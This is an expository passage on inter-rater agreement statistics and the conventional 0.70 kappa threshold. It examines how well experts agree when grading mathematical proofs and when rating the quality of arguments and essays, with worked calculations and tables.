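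The argument also applies to a particular use of the labels, which is to look for associations across a data set. A developer who uses a rubric to decide whether to keep an individual proof has a different problem. Krippendorff allowed for this, and Carletta repeats his caveat that the acceptable level of agreement depends entirely on how the coding will be used. She adds that discourse may be inherently harder to code than the material in many earlier studies, such as newspaper articles sorted by subject, and that it remained to be seen whether her field could reach reasonable agreement. Later authors can easily lose these caveats when they copy the numbers. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, a linguistic study from the following years, cites Carletta for the thresholds and gives the lower one as 0.68.

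McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, wrote for medical researchers and set a minimum of 0.60. She considers the usual labels too generous, though she attributes them to Cohen rather than Landis and Koch. She treats disagreement as error. She reasons that if raters agree on 61% of items, almost 40% of the data are faulty, which in medicine could lead to harmful changes in practice. She also squares kappa to estimate how much of the data is accurate.

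Her concern about the consequences is sound, but her arithmetic overstates the error. When two raters disagree on 20% of yes-or-no items, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those items. If they err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 11% of the time. With balanced labels, kappa is then 0.60, and squaring it would suggest that only 36% of the data are accurate. There is no reason to square kappa, because it is already a share of variance in this model.

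McHugh did change the labels. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study that uses both scales, lists 0.60 to 0.79 as "moderate" on McHugh's. A kappa of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" for Landis and Koch and "moderate" for McHugh, and it supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

The number 0.70 is also familiar from a different statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a test vary together. (It is not the same as Krippendorff's alpha.) The psychologist Jum Nunnally wrote in the 1978 edition of *Psychometric Theory* that 0.70 was enough in the early stages of research, where greater reliability would not repay the time and effort. He asked for 0.80 in basic research and at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. In its standardized form, for $k$ items with an average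 correlation of $\bar r$, the coefficient is

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Ten items with an average correlation of only 0.19 reach 0.70, because the coefficient measures the reliability of the total score, and random errors partly cancel in a total. Kappa between two graders instead measures how reliable a single grader's marks are. Nunnally's convention therefore doesn't support using 0.70 for kappa, though it may have made the number look natural there.

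### Random errors and systematic errors

Carletta later questioned whether any fixed threshold suits data for machine learning. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Dennis Reidsma and Carletta used simulations to show that a learning system can tolerate labels of low reliability if the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements follow a pattern, the system can learn the pattern along with the real property. Its measured performance is then higher than its real performance, even when the agreement coefficient exceeds 0.8.

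Random and systematic errors can produce the same kappa. Suppose 50 of 100 proofs are valid, and a first grader marks all of them correctly. If a second grader makes 15 random errors, spread evenly over valid and invalid proofs, kappa is 0.70. Kappa is also 0.70 if the second grader's only mistake is to accept every "proof by example", and 15 of the invalid proofs are of that kind.

The careless grader marks each kind of proof correctly most of the time, so a model trained on many of those marks can still learn the right rule. A model trained on the other grader's marks learns to accept proofs by example. Testing it against more of that grader's marks would not reveal the fault, because the marks contain the same mistake. A developer should therefore read the disagreements as well as count them. A criterion with a kappa of 0.6 and scattered errors may be safer to train on than one with a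 kappa of 0.8 and a consistent error.

### How researchers use the bar now

Davide and Collovà call 0.70 the conventional threshold for a five-level scale, without citing a source. On the 25 answers that mattered most, their two raters gave the same one of five labels 68% of the time, for a kappa of 0.54 (one passage of the paper gives 0.45). With the labels reduced to "corrected" and "not corrected", the raters agreed on 84% and kappa was 0.68. Davide and Collovà concluded that the rubric's finer distinctions were not reliable and based their results on the two-label version.

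That was a sensible decision, but the two-way version, with a kappa of 0.68, would also have failed a strict threshold of 0.70. With only 25 answers, that failure means very little. If the raters had agreed on one more answer, kappa would have been about 0.76, and an approximate 95% interval around 0.68 runs from 0.40 to 0.97. In an earlier round, with a language model in place of one of the human raters, the two-way version would have passed with 0.76, while the five-level one scored 0.42.

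Other researchers use a different bar. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models agree with each other when judging a medical chatbot's answers. They cite McHugh for a kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard, and add in a footnote that many texts argue for a minimum kappa of 0.80. But McHugh wrote that many texts recommend 80% agreement, without correction for chance. For two balanced labels, 80% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of 0.60, so the two standards are the same. This error doesn't affect their conclusion, since the average kappa between the models was 0.118.

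The Landis and Koch bands also remain in use. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) applies them to agreement between a language model and expert reviewers of child-welfare records. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls it a category error to use these bands as a standard for model judges. He proposes minimums for Krippendorff's alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model may be deployed. Only the 0.67 minimum comes from Krippendorff's own recommendation. Caban also sets a minimum of 0.70 for how closely simulated users must match real ones, which he describes as a round number just above Krippendorff's 0.67.

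Caban also examined how 55 papers report agreement when evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. He counts 26 (47%) that give no chance-corrected statistic. Five more give only raw agreement, so by his own categories the total appears to be 31. Some of these papers had no agreement to report because their benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, score answers with a fixed program, and Caban acknowledges that agreement between raters is undefined without a second rater. He chose papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the percentages don't estimate how common each failure is in the field.

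He finds that only 11 of the 55 papers use a suitable coefficient and state both a threshold and a reason for their choice. He classes the other 44, or 80%, as misusing agreement statistics, reporting them incompletely or omitting them. To check this coding, he had three language models code all the papers independently. Krippendorff's alpha among the four coders was 0.834 for which coefficient a paper reported, but only 0.549 for whether the paper had used it correctly. The coders' estimates of the misuse rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

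The second value is below Caban's minimum for exploratory work, so he reports the 80% with that range and bases his argument on the count of 26. The agreement test was useful here because it separated a question that a coder can answer by finding a number in the paper from one that requires judgment about the study's design, and because it led Caban to weaken a claim.

### A rule made from two practices

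There seems to be no published source for the full rule, which is to use a rubric if kappa reaches about 0.7 and preference judgments otherwise. The rule combines two separate practices.

Carletta, McHugh, Jarmak and Caban all write about checking agreement before relying on people's labels. They discuss what to do when agreement is too low, but none of them recommends switching to comparisons. Carletta points to techniques for tracing the disagreement to particular coders, categories or kinds of item. For the extreme case of a negative kappa, McHugh recommends retraining the raters or redesigning the instrument. Jarmak would revise the rubric, and Caban would conclude that the property is not specified well enough to measure.

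The other practice is to ask for comparisons when people find absolute scores hard to give, as Habernal and Gurevych did with arguments. That difficulty is a reason to use comparisons, but it doesn't establish the kappa at which a developer should switch.

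## Do experts agree on whether a proof is valid?

Experts mostly agree on whether an ordinary proof is correct. Validity should be one of the easier semantic properties to agree on, since each step of a proof either follows from what came before or does not. Experts agree much less on what is wrong with a faulty proof and how much credit it deserves.

### Proofs written by people

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

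The researchers also gave the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had raised for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds. Someone who had merely overlooked a gap should have changed their verdict once they heard about it, so the disagreement probably came from different ideas of how much a proof has to justify. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

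One argument can show that standards differ, but not how often the difference matters. It also can't produce a useful kappa, because kappa compares agreement on the same item with agreement across items, and here there is only one item. With 109 raters, Fleiss' kappa would be −1/108, or about −0.01, whether the raters split nearly evenly or only one dissented.

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. There was a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they considered both atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

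A rubric can deal with unusual methods by including a rule about them, such as whether a picture may replace a deduction. But the consensus on typical proofs is weaker evidence for grading than it seems. The mathematicians agreed that those proofs were valid, which doesn't show that they would agree on which flawed proofs to reject.

An older experiment, reported in Weber's 2008 paper *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, did include flawed proofs. Eight mathematicians, none of them number theorists, thought aloud as they judged arguments in number theory. The first four, presented as students' work, claimed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, but only one was valid. Undergraduates in an earlier study had initially done no better than chance on the same four, whereas Weber presents the mathematicians as able to judge them successfully. Six of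 the eight finished all four in under ten minutes.

The next four arguments were harder. Three were valid, including two from the *American Mathematical Monthly*, and Weber had written the other one to contain a flaw. Each mathematician had up to 45 minutes, and five finished only two arguments. Someone who grades hundreds of model-written proofs can't read them all at that pace.

Weber also found that the mathematicians validated a proof differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written it. A reader may let a colleague skip a step that a student is supposed to show. It isn't obvious which standard a language model should meet, so a rubric for model-written proofs needs to specify one.

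### Correct or incorrect

*The Open Proof Corpus* provides the best evidence that people can agree on a simple verdict. Its 13 judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their countries' selection for it, labelled 5,062 model-written proofs correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs received verdicts from two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

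If the judges accepted 43% of the twice-graded proofs, matching the share of correct proofs in the whole corpus, the agreement expected by chance is 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51, and kappa is (0.904 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.80. With about 500 proofs, an approximate 95% interval is 0.75 to 0.86, although it should be somewhat wider because many of the proofs address the same problems. Kappa would be at least 0.70 for any acceptance rate between 20% and 80%, so the 43% assumption matters little.

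Some features of the grading process may have made agreement easier. Judges could decline a proof they found too complex or convoluted, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. After several hundred proofs, they also began to see summaries of possible errors written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with that model's verdicts. That is reassuring, but two judges who read the same summary may still have noticed, and missed, the same errors.

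### Partial credit and kinds of error

Graders agreed less when they had to judge more than whether a proof was correct. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected research-level problems from mathematicians, who then graded the models' answers to their own problems. The mathematicians scored each answer from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution) and marked eight yes-or-no items about its errors and achievements. To test reliability, several people independently graded answers to 43 of the problems, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons.

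The main text reports about 90% agreement on overall progress, but this counts scores that differ by one point as agreement. The graders gave exactly the same score in only 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6%. That margin is generous on a four-point scale, because two people picking scores uniformly at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time.

If both graders use the four scores with the same frequencies, the exact agreement expected by chance is at least 25%, so unweighted kappa is at most (0.562 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.42. Quadratic weights penalize small disagreements less than large ones. If the four scores are equally common, the weighted kappa is 0.70 when all disagreements of more than one point are of two points, and 0.49 when they are all of three.

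For the eight yes-or-no marks, Schmitt and colleagues report raw agreement. Converting it to kappa requires an assumption about how often graders answered yes. The table below uses an even split and an 80–20 split, with both graders answering yes equally often:

| Mark | Raw agreement | Kappa, even split | Kappa, 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Problem understanding | 81.5% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
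| Useful progress | 75.9% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Hallucinated facts | 74.4% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Conceptual error | 74.0% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Calculation error | 70.4% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Mathematical insight | 68.9% | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Incorrect logic | 66.7% | 0.33 | −0.04 |

For "incorrect logic", the graders' observed agreement was 0.667. If their labels were split evenly, the agreement expected by chance would be 0.50, and kappa would be (0.667 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.33. If the split were 80–20, chance agreement would be 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68, slightly above the observed agreement, and kappa would be −0.04.

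When graders say yes equally often, the agreement expected by chance is lowest if their answers split evenly between yes and no. Even then, a mark with raw agreement below 85% can't reach 0.70. Only "correct end result" passes, and a program can often check that one anyway.

The conversion is approximate, partly because graders could also answer "not sure". The error rates in the main results cannot replace the missing frequencies. Graders there found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of model solutions, and two graders who each flag 10% of solutions can disagree on at most 20% of them. But graders in the reliability test disagreed about conceptual errors 26% of the time, so they must have flagged more solutions or used "not sure".

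Graders can disagree about "incorrect logic" and still agree on whether a proof is valid, so the low figure for that category doesn't mean they disagreed about validity on a third of the answers. Two graders could both reject the polynomial proof at the start of this reference but disagree on two marks, if one counts generalizing from two examples as incorrect logic and the other counts it as a conceptual misunderstanding. The grading interface had space for notes on such decisions, and gave the example of counting matrix errors as calculation and theory errors as logic. Notes like these help a grader stay consistent, but a second grader may settle on a different rule.

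The olympiad marking schemes of Ma and colleagues are more specific, since they award points for particular steps in each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Five experts with national olympiad or Putnam-level experience then scored 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. Of these proofs, 41% (about 178) had more than one grader, and the graders' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

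This is more impressive than the 89.6% for research problems, because two random scores on an eight-point scale, with every score equally likely, would be within one point of each other only 34% of the time. But many scores were low, with averages from 1.26 to 3.09 depending on the competition, so the agreement expected by chance was probably higher. Agreement within one point also doesn't show how well the experts agreed on validity, since a complete proof and one with a minor gap may be only a point apart.

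The benchmark *GTBench* (2026) reports kappa for experts who graded graduate-level graph theory proofs written by language models. One pair of experts reached 0.77 on proofs written without special prompting, but only 0.48 on proofs for which the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A second pair scored between 0.52 and 0.57. *GTBench* attributes these results to different readings of the boundaries for partial credit.

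That is plausible, but prevalence and sampling error could also have contributed to the drop. Apart from GPT-5, the models produced correct proofs less than a third of the time, so a modest change in the mix of answers could change kappa. Whatever the cause, the first pair would have met a kappa threshold of 0.7 on one batch of proofs and missed it on the other.

Rubric grading also gives uneven results on students' proofs. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used 30 submissions to a five-part proof problem from a university course on economics and computing. One graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant independently graded each submission, and they chose the same rubric level for solution quality 86.7% of the time. If there had been only two levels, this agreement would have given a kappa of 0.73 with grades split evenly between them and 0.58 with grades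 split 80–20.

The average hides large differences between the parts. The assistants agreed on 97%, 100% and 93% of answers to three parts, but on only 73% and 70% of answers to the other two. With 30 answers per part, the 95% interval for the lowest figure is 53% to 87%. The overall kappa for a problem could therefore meet the required threshold even if the grading of one part was unreliable.

### Independent grades and agreed grades

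The agreement figures above all come from independent grades, but the final labels in these datasets sometimes come from discussion, which is how Ma and colleagues had their experts resolve disagreements. *QEDBENCH* used 48 graders, who judged proofs in their own fields. It assigned two independent experts to a problem whenever possible and had a third adjudicate disagreements, so its final scores don't show how often the first two agreed.

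Confusing independent grades with agreed ones can also make a new grader look better than it is. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts independently graded 65 answers and then reconciled their differences. The best language models matched the reconciled grades as well as the experts' independent grades had matched each other, or slightly better.

Comparing models' agreement with reconciled grades to the agreement between two experts favours the models, because reconciled grades should contain fewer mistakes than either expert's own. Suppose three graders are each right about 92% of the time on a balanced set of proofs and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them then agree with a kappa of 0.70. If the first two reconcile their grades and remove every mistake, the third matches the reconciled grades on 92% of the proofs, for a kappa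 of 0.84. The third grader would therefore appear to beat human agreement despite being no more accurate than the other two.

In a pilot for *The Open Proof Corpus*, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, which helped refine the instructions for the whole panel. Ma and colleagues also calibrated their experts before the main round. Such preparation is legitimate, but the results partly reflect agreement among people who had discussed borderline cases. Someone who has only read the rubric might agree with them less.

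### What divides graders

Most of the disagreements in *The Open Proof Corpus* happened because one judge missed an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. Mahinpei and colleagues often found the same cause when two teaching assistants disagreed. Both graders would presumably have given the same verdict if both had seen the error, so these disagreements are compatible with a clear standard of validity.

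They still affect the labels. *The Open Proof Corpus* estimates from its 90.4% agreement that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. Suppose also that all the mistakes are missed errors, so that judges never reject a valid proof but miss the flaw in an invalid one with probability $m$. Each judge rejects 57% of the proofs, and the two disagree when one rejects a proof whose flaw the other misses. Then

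$$2\times 0.57\times m = 0.096,$$

which gives $m \approx 0.084$. Each judge wrongly accepts about 5% of all proofs, but these make up 12% of the proofs that the judge accepts. A developer who trained a model on proofs that a single judge had accepted would be using about one flawed proof in eight. If some flaws are so subtle that both judges tend to miss them, the true share is higher, and the agreement figure doesn't reveal it.

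Graders can notice the same gap in a proof but disagree about whether the writer had to fill it. *QEDBENCH* makes this choice explicit with two rubrics for each problem. The course-specific rubric follows textbook definitions and calls for step-by-step derivations, while the expert rubric allows a proof to skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The same proof could deserve different scores under the two rubrics, even if both graders read it correctly.

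In the teaching study, Mahinpei and colleagues also had a grading system built on OpenAI's o3-mini apply the rubric. It sometimes gave lower marks for skipped steps that the course allowed. On the last part of the problem, the two assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but each agreed with the system only 33% of the time. Some of the assistants' agreement must therefore have come from knowing course conventions that the rubric did not fully spell out.

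Research mathematicians routinely rely on theorems without proving them. Weber quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who recalls that many generally known results in a field may have no known written source. A grader from outside the field can't easily tell such a result from one a model has invented.

In the reliability test by Schmitt and colleagues, the second grader sometimes marked a solution as incorrect because they didn't know that a result cited by the model existed and applied to the problem. The researchers expect fewer such mistakes from the people who wrote the problems, who do the actual grading. If so, the test understates how reliable two specialists in the same area would be, but it still shows how a less specialized grader can make mistakes with the same instructions.

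**Major and minor gaps.** Two graders can find the same flaw, agree that the writer should have avoided it, and still deduct different amounts. The marking scheme for the polynomial problem caps the score for a flawed lemma and takes off one point for a minor gap, such as failing to use the fact that two roots differ, but graders have to decide which gaps are minor. The boundaries for partial credit caused similar disagreements in *GTBench*. Mahinpei and colleagues saw these disagreements mainly between people and the language model, which often found the right mistakes but treated them as more serious than people did.

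A developer can tell overlooked errors from different standards by showing graders each other's reasons after they have graded independently. A grader who then changes the verdict probably missed something. One who sees the objection and still accepts the proof is applying a different standard, as most of those who had accepted the calculus argument seem to have done. Graders who overlook errors need to read more carefully, while disagreement over standards calls for a more precise rubric.

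### Validity and novelty

A valid proof can still be routine. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) studied how well topologists agree on which of two proofs takes the less standard mathematical route. The proofs were in the formal language Lean, so a program had already checked that they were valid.

Three raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 on 76 distinct pairs. They were unanimous on 49 of them, so pairwise agreement averaged about 76%. Kappa was 0.75 on the 12 pairs that Somani picked by hand as contrasts, and 0.48 on the other 64, which he drew from across the range of score differences produced by his automatic measure of novelty. A developer who tested only the hand-picked pairs would conclude that novelty passes the agreement test.

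Somani originally had four raters but excluded one after computing the results with all four. Removing a rater at that stage can inflate agreement, but he had good grounds. The excluded rater spent a median of about seven seconds on items that Somani expected to take 90 to 120 seconds to read, and often gave inconsistent answers when the same pair came up again. Even after the exclusion, kappa was well below 0.7.

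The figures of 0.52 for novelty and about 0.80 for correctness are only roughly comparable, because the tasks, proofs and experts were all different. Experts can also agree on some informal qualities of a proof. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, found extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians who compared proofs of the same proposition by how well each proof explained it.

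### Verdicts at a bar of 0.7

For proofs, the agreement test favours coarse rubrics. Graders agree enough to pass the test when they judge whether a proof is correct, but not on most of the criteria for what is wrong with it. Breaking a judgment into parts makes a score more informative but gives graders more distinctions to disagree about. Awarding points for specific steps may avoid some of this disagreement. The results for olympiad problems are encouraging, but agreement within one point is too loose a measure to confirm that.

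The table gives the answer for each form of the question. For studies that report only raw agreement, the kappa values depend on the assumptions described above.

| Question for the graders | Agreement | Kappa | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this competition proof correct? | 90.4% | About 0.80 | Pass |
| Is the end result of this research-level answer correct? | 93.7% | 0.80 to 0.87 | Pass |
| Does the answer contain incorrect logic? | 66.7% | At most 0.33 | Fail |
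| How much progress does it make, from 0 to 3? | 56.2% identical | At most 0.42, unweighted | Fail |
| How many points out of 7 does this olympiad proof earn? | 87.5% within one point | Unknown | Undecided |
| How much credit does this graph theory proof deserve? | Reported as kappa | 0.48 to 0.77 | Depends on the graders and the batch |
| Which rubric level fits this student's solution? | 86.7% | Roughly 0.58 to 0.73 | Borderline |
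| Which of two valid proofs takes the less standard route? | About 76% | 0.52 | Fail |

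## Do readers agree on whether an argument is sound?

Readers agree less on whether an everyday argument is sound than on whether a proof is valid. Someone grading a proof can take its hypotheses as given and check what follows from them. To call an argument sound, a reader must also decide whether its premises are true, or at least acceptable. Few everyday arguments are deductive, so the reader has to judge whether the premises support the conclusion strongly enough. Readers can't settle either question by logic, as we saw with the post on compulsory physical education.

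Combining several judgments also lowers agreement slightly. Suppose two raters judge whether arguments are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and on each criterion each rater accepts 80% of the arguments and their kappa is 0.70. They then both accept 75.2% of the arguments on each criterion. If the criteria are unrelated, they both accept 0.752³ = 42.5% on all three, while each rater alone accepts 0.8³ = 51.2%. Kappa for the combined verdict is (0.425 − 0.512²)/(0.512 − 0.512²) = 0.65. If agreement on soundness is far below 0.65, the separate judgments are probably unreliable too.

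### Fifteen dimensions of argument quality

Wachsmuth and colleagues compared theories of argument from Aristotle onward and organized them into a taxonomy with three branches. The logical branch is cogency, the dimension closest to soundness. The rhetorical branch is effectiveness, or success in persuading the audience. The dialectical branch is reasonableness, which means helping to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept. These three branches divide into 11 narrower dimensions, and adding overall quality makes 15 dimensions in total.

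Some criteria for judging arguments have a local and a global version. A premise is locally relevant if it bears on the argument's own conclusion, while an argument is globally relevant if it helps settle the wider debate. Global sufficiency requires an argument to answer objections. The possible objections may be endless, so only those the author could have anticipated count, and raters have to decide which those are.

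Seven of the researchers tried the taxonomy on 20 comments, and alpha was at most 0.22 on every dimension. They discussed the results and refined the guidelines. Three of them, two with doctorates and one doctoral student, then rated 320 posts from debate websites on a scale of 1 (low) to 3 (high). All three considered 304 of the posts to be arguments.

For each dimension, Wachsmuth and colleagues published the alpha of whichever two experts agreed most. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, give the values for all three:

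| Dimension | What the rater judges | Closest pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Local acceptability | Premises worth believing | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Local relevance | Premises that bear on the conclusion | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Local sufficiency | Enough support to draw the conclusion | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| **Effectiveness** | Success in persuading the audience | 0.45 | 0.33 |
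| Credibility | An author who seems worth trusting | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Emotional appeal | Emotions that open the audience to the argument | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Clarity | Correct, unambiguous language | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Appropriateness | Language that suits the issue | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Arrangement | Points in the right order | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| **Reasonableness** | An acceptable contribution to resolving the issue | 0.50 | 0.45 |
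| Global acceptability | An argument the audience would allow in the debate | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Global relevance | Help in reaching a final conclusion | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Global sufficiency | Answers to foreseeable objections | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| **Overall quality** | Everything together | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Agreement does not come near 0.7 on any dimension. The values for the closest pair also overstate agreement, because they depend on choosing the pair after seeing the ratings.

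With only three possible scores, at least two of three raters will often match by chance. Wachsmuth and colleagues point out that at least two of their three experts usually gave the same score, and on cogency they did so for 91.8% of the arguments. If the experts had rated at random, using each score as often as it appears among the majority scores for cogency, at least two would have matched about 90% of the time.

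The experts also differed in how far their scores were from the majority score. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, found that one expert differed from the majority by 0.17 points on average for cogency, while the other two differed by 0.28 and 0.32. On five dimensions, one expert was further from the majority than a program that predicted scores from textual features such as length and pronouns, even though that expert's own ratings helped form the majority.

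Expertise doesn't seem to have helped much. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues asked 108 undergraduates to rate the same posts using simpler definitions. The students' alpha for cogency was 0.38, the same as the experts'. This comparison favours the students, because when an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. Across all dimensions, alpha was 0.37 among the students and 0.40 among the experts, but only 0.25 between the two groups, so they seem to have had somewhat different standards.

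### Linguists, crowds and friends giving speeches

Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, tried to make the task easier. They ran 14 pilot studies with four trained linguists, cut the number of scores from 15 to four, and turned the narrower dimensions into questions for raters to keep in mind. They also used a five-point scale because the linguists found the steps on a three-point scale too large. Their GAQCorpus contains 5,285 texts from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews, with each review treated as an argument for its star rating.

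The first two columns of values below show alpha among the linguists in pilot studies. The last two compare the linguists' average score with that of ten crowd workers on the finished corpus.

| Type of text | Linguists, cogency | Linguists, overall | Linguists and crowd, cogency | Linguists and crowd, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Debates | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
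| Restaurant reviews | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Average ratings should agree better than individual ratings because random errors partly cancel, and they did on the question-and-answer site. They agreed less well on the debates, which suggests that the linguists and the crowd applied different standards to political arguments.

Raters sometimes disagreed about what the argument was. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, describe a post that defends censorship because free speech might lead people to challenge "Our Leader's beliefs". Its writer says he has to argue for this side because his government gives him no freedom of speech. Three linguists gave the post 1, 5 and 2 out of 5 for effectiveness, and 4, 4 and 2 for cogency. The post is a terrible defence of censorship but makes a good case against it when read as satire. Lauscher and colleagues found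 that irony and rhetorical questions often divided the raters.

A much simpler question produced even less agreement. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 short arguments for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*. Ten crowd workers read each argument and answered yes or no when asked whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, whatever their own opinion. The average kappa between workers was 0.12.

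Careless work can't explain this result, because the same workers reached an average kappa of 0.83 when they marked which side each argument was on. Gretz and colleagues had also picked them for their reliability in earlier tasks and removed anyone who failed more than 20% of hidden test questions. The workers answered yes more often than no, which lowers kappa somewhat, but they also seem to have had very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

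The raters' judgments still shared a weak signal. If single raters agree at 0.12, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives the average of five raters a reliability of 5 × 0.12/(1 + 4 × 0.12) = 0.41. Gretz and colleagues randomly split the ten judgments on each argument into two sets of five, and the two sets' scores correlated at 0.42. By the same formula, ten raters reach 0.58 and 18 reach 0.70. A developer could therefore get a usable quality score by averaging many raters, but one person's verdict on this question is of little use.

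These corpora are evidence about human raters, not current language models. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on the debate posts, but both models are several generations old.

### Essays that come close to the bar or clear it

Agreement is much higher on student essays. *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024) covers 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. Two trained undergraduates scored each essay from 1 to 4 in half-point steps, first on ten traits and then for overall quality. Alpha was 0.755 for overall quality and ranged from 0.602 to 0.668 across the ten traits. The trait closest to soundness is persuasiveness, or how convincingly the essay argues for its thesis, and its alpha was 0.655. Li and Ng began annotating the essays in 2009, so not all the ratings are recent.

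Agreement was higher still in Stahl, Michel and colleagues (2024), *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*. Two experts in language education independently rated 120 German essays by fifth-graders and ninth-graders, also on a seven-point scale:

| Criterion | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Relevance: the essay fits the prompt | 0.77 |
| Structure: the points are coherent and well connected | 0.84 |
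| Style: the use of language is adequate | 0.92 |
| Content: the selection of content serves the essay's goal | 0.95 |
| Overall impression | 0.95 |

All five criteria pass the test at 0.7. A developer who looked only at this study might conclude that argument quality can be checked with a rubric, but the debate posts would suggest the opposite.

### Why the results differ

Li and Ng also report quadratically weighted kappa, which is about 0.05 higher than alpha on every score. With a threshold of 0.7, only overall quality passes using alpha, while persuasiveness, organization, cohesion and vocabulary also pass using weighted kappa. The choice of coefficient affects whether traits near the threshold pass, but it can't explain the difference between 0.44 and 0.95.

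Agreement coefficients rise when the items differ more in quality, which may have raised alpha in the German sample because it included both ten-year-olds and teenagers. But an alpha of 0.95 means that only about 5% of the variance comes from error. If the standard deviation of real quality had been half as large and the errors had stayed the same, alpha would still have been (0.95/4)/(0.95/4 + 0.05) = 0.83.

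Li and Ng's results also count against this explanation. About 90% of their essays received an overall score of 2.5, 3 or 3.5, so the set was not especially varied. Final scores varied most for thesis clarity and prompt adherence, yet raters agreed less on these two traits than on persuasiveness. Wachsmuth and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately sampled both high-quality and weaker arguments.

Training alone isn't enough to make raters agree, since Ng and colleagues' linguists had plenty of it. Selection may matter more. Li and Ng trained more than 30 applicants and hired the six whose scores on sample essays were closest to the expected ones. Stahl and colleagues had three annotators label the structure of the essays, then kept the two most reliable to rate quality. In the pilot by Wachsmuth and colleagues, seven people used the same guidelines. Alpha was at most 0.22 for the whole group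 but between 0.23 and 0.60 for the three who agreed best on each dimension.

Choosing raters who agree shows that a shared standard is possible, but not that the written criteria would lead other competent people to it.

Better instructions improve agreement. Ng and colleagues had a crowd rate 200 of the old debate posts on the original three-point scale using the simplified guidelines, then compared the average ratings with the original experts' scores. Alpha was 0.46 for cogency and 0.48 for reasonableness, compared with 0.27 and 0.13 in an earlier crowd study with more complicated guidelines. The two studies used different workers, so the guidelines may not account for all of the improvement.

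*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a similar improvement among annotators looking for political tweets with unstated premises. Over four rounds of training, as the researchers refined the guidelines, alpha for three categories rose from 0.100 to 0.412, which is still far below 0.7. The annotators had to write out the premises and conclusion they saw in each tweet, which left less room for different readings.

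Missing rules led to disagreements among Li and Ng's raters. On thesis clarity, some raters gave high scores to essays whose thesis was clear but never stated, and others did not. On prompt adherence, they disagreed about essays that addressed only one part of a two-part prompt. Scores on these two traits differed by more than half a point for about 20% of the essays, compared with 5% to 12% for the other scores. Both disputes ended once the raters agreed on a rule. It is harder to imagine a similar rule for how much evidence is enough.

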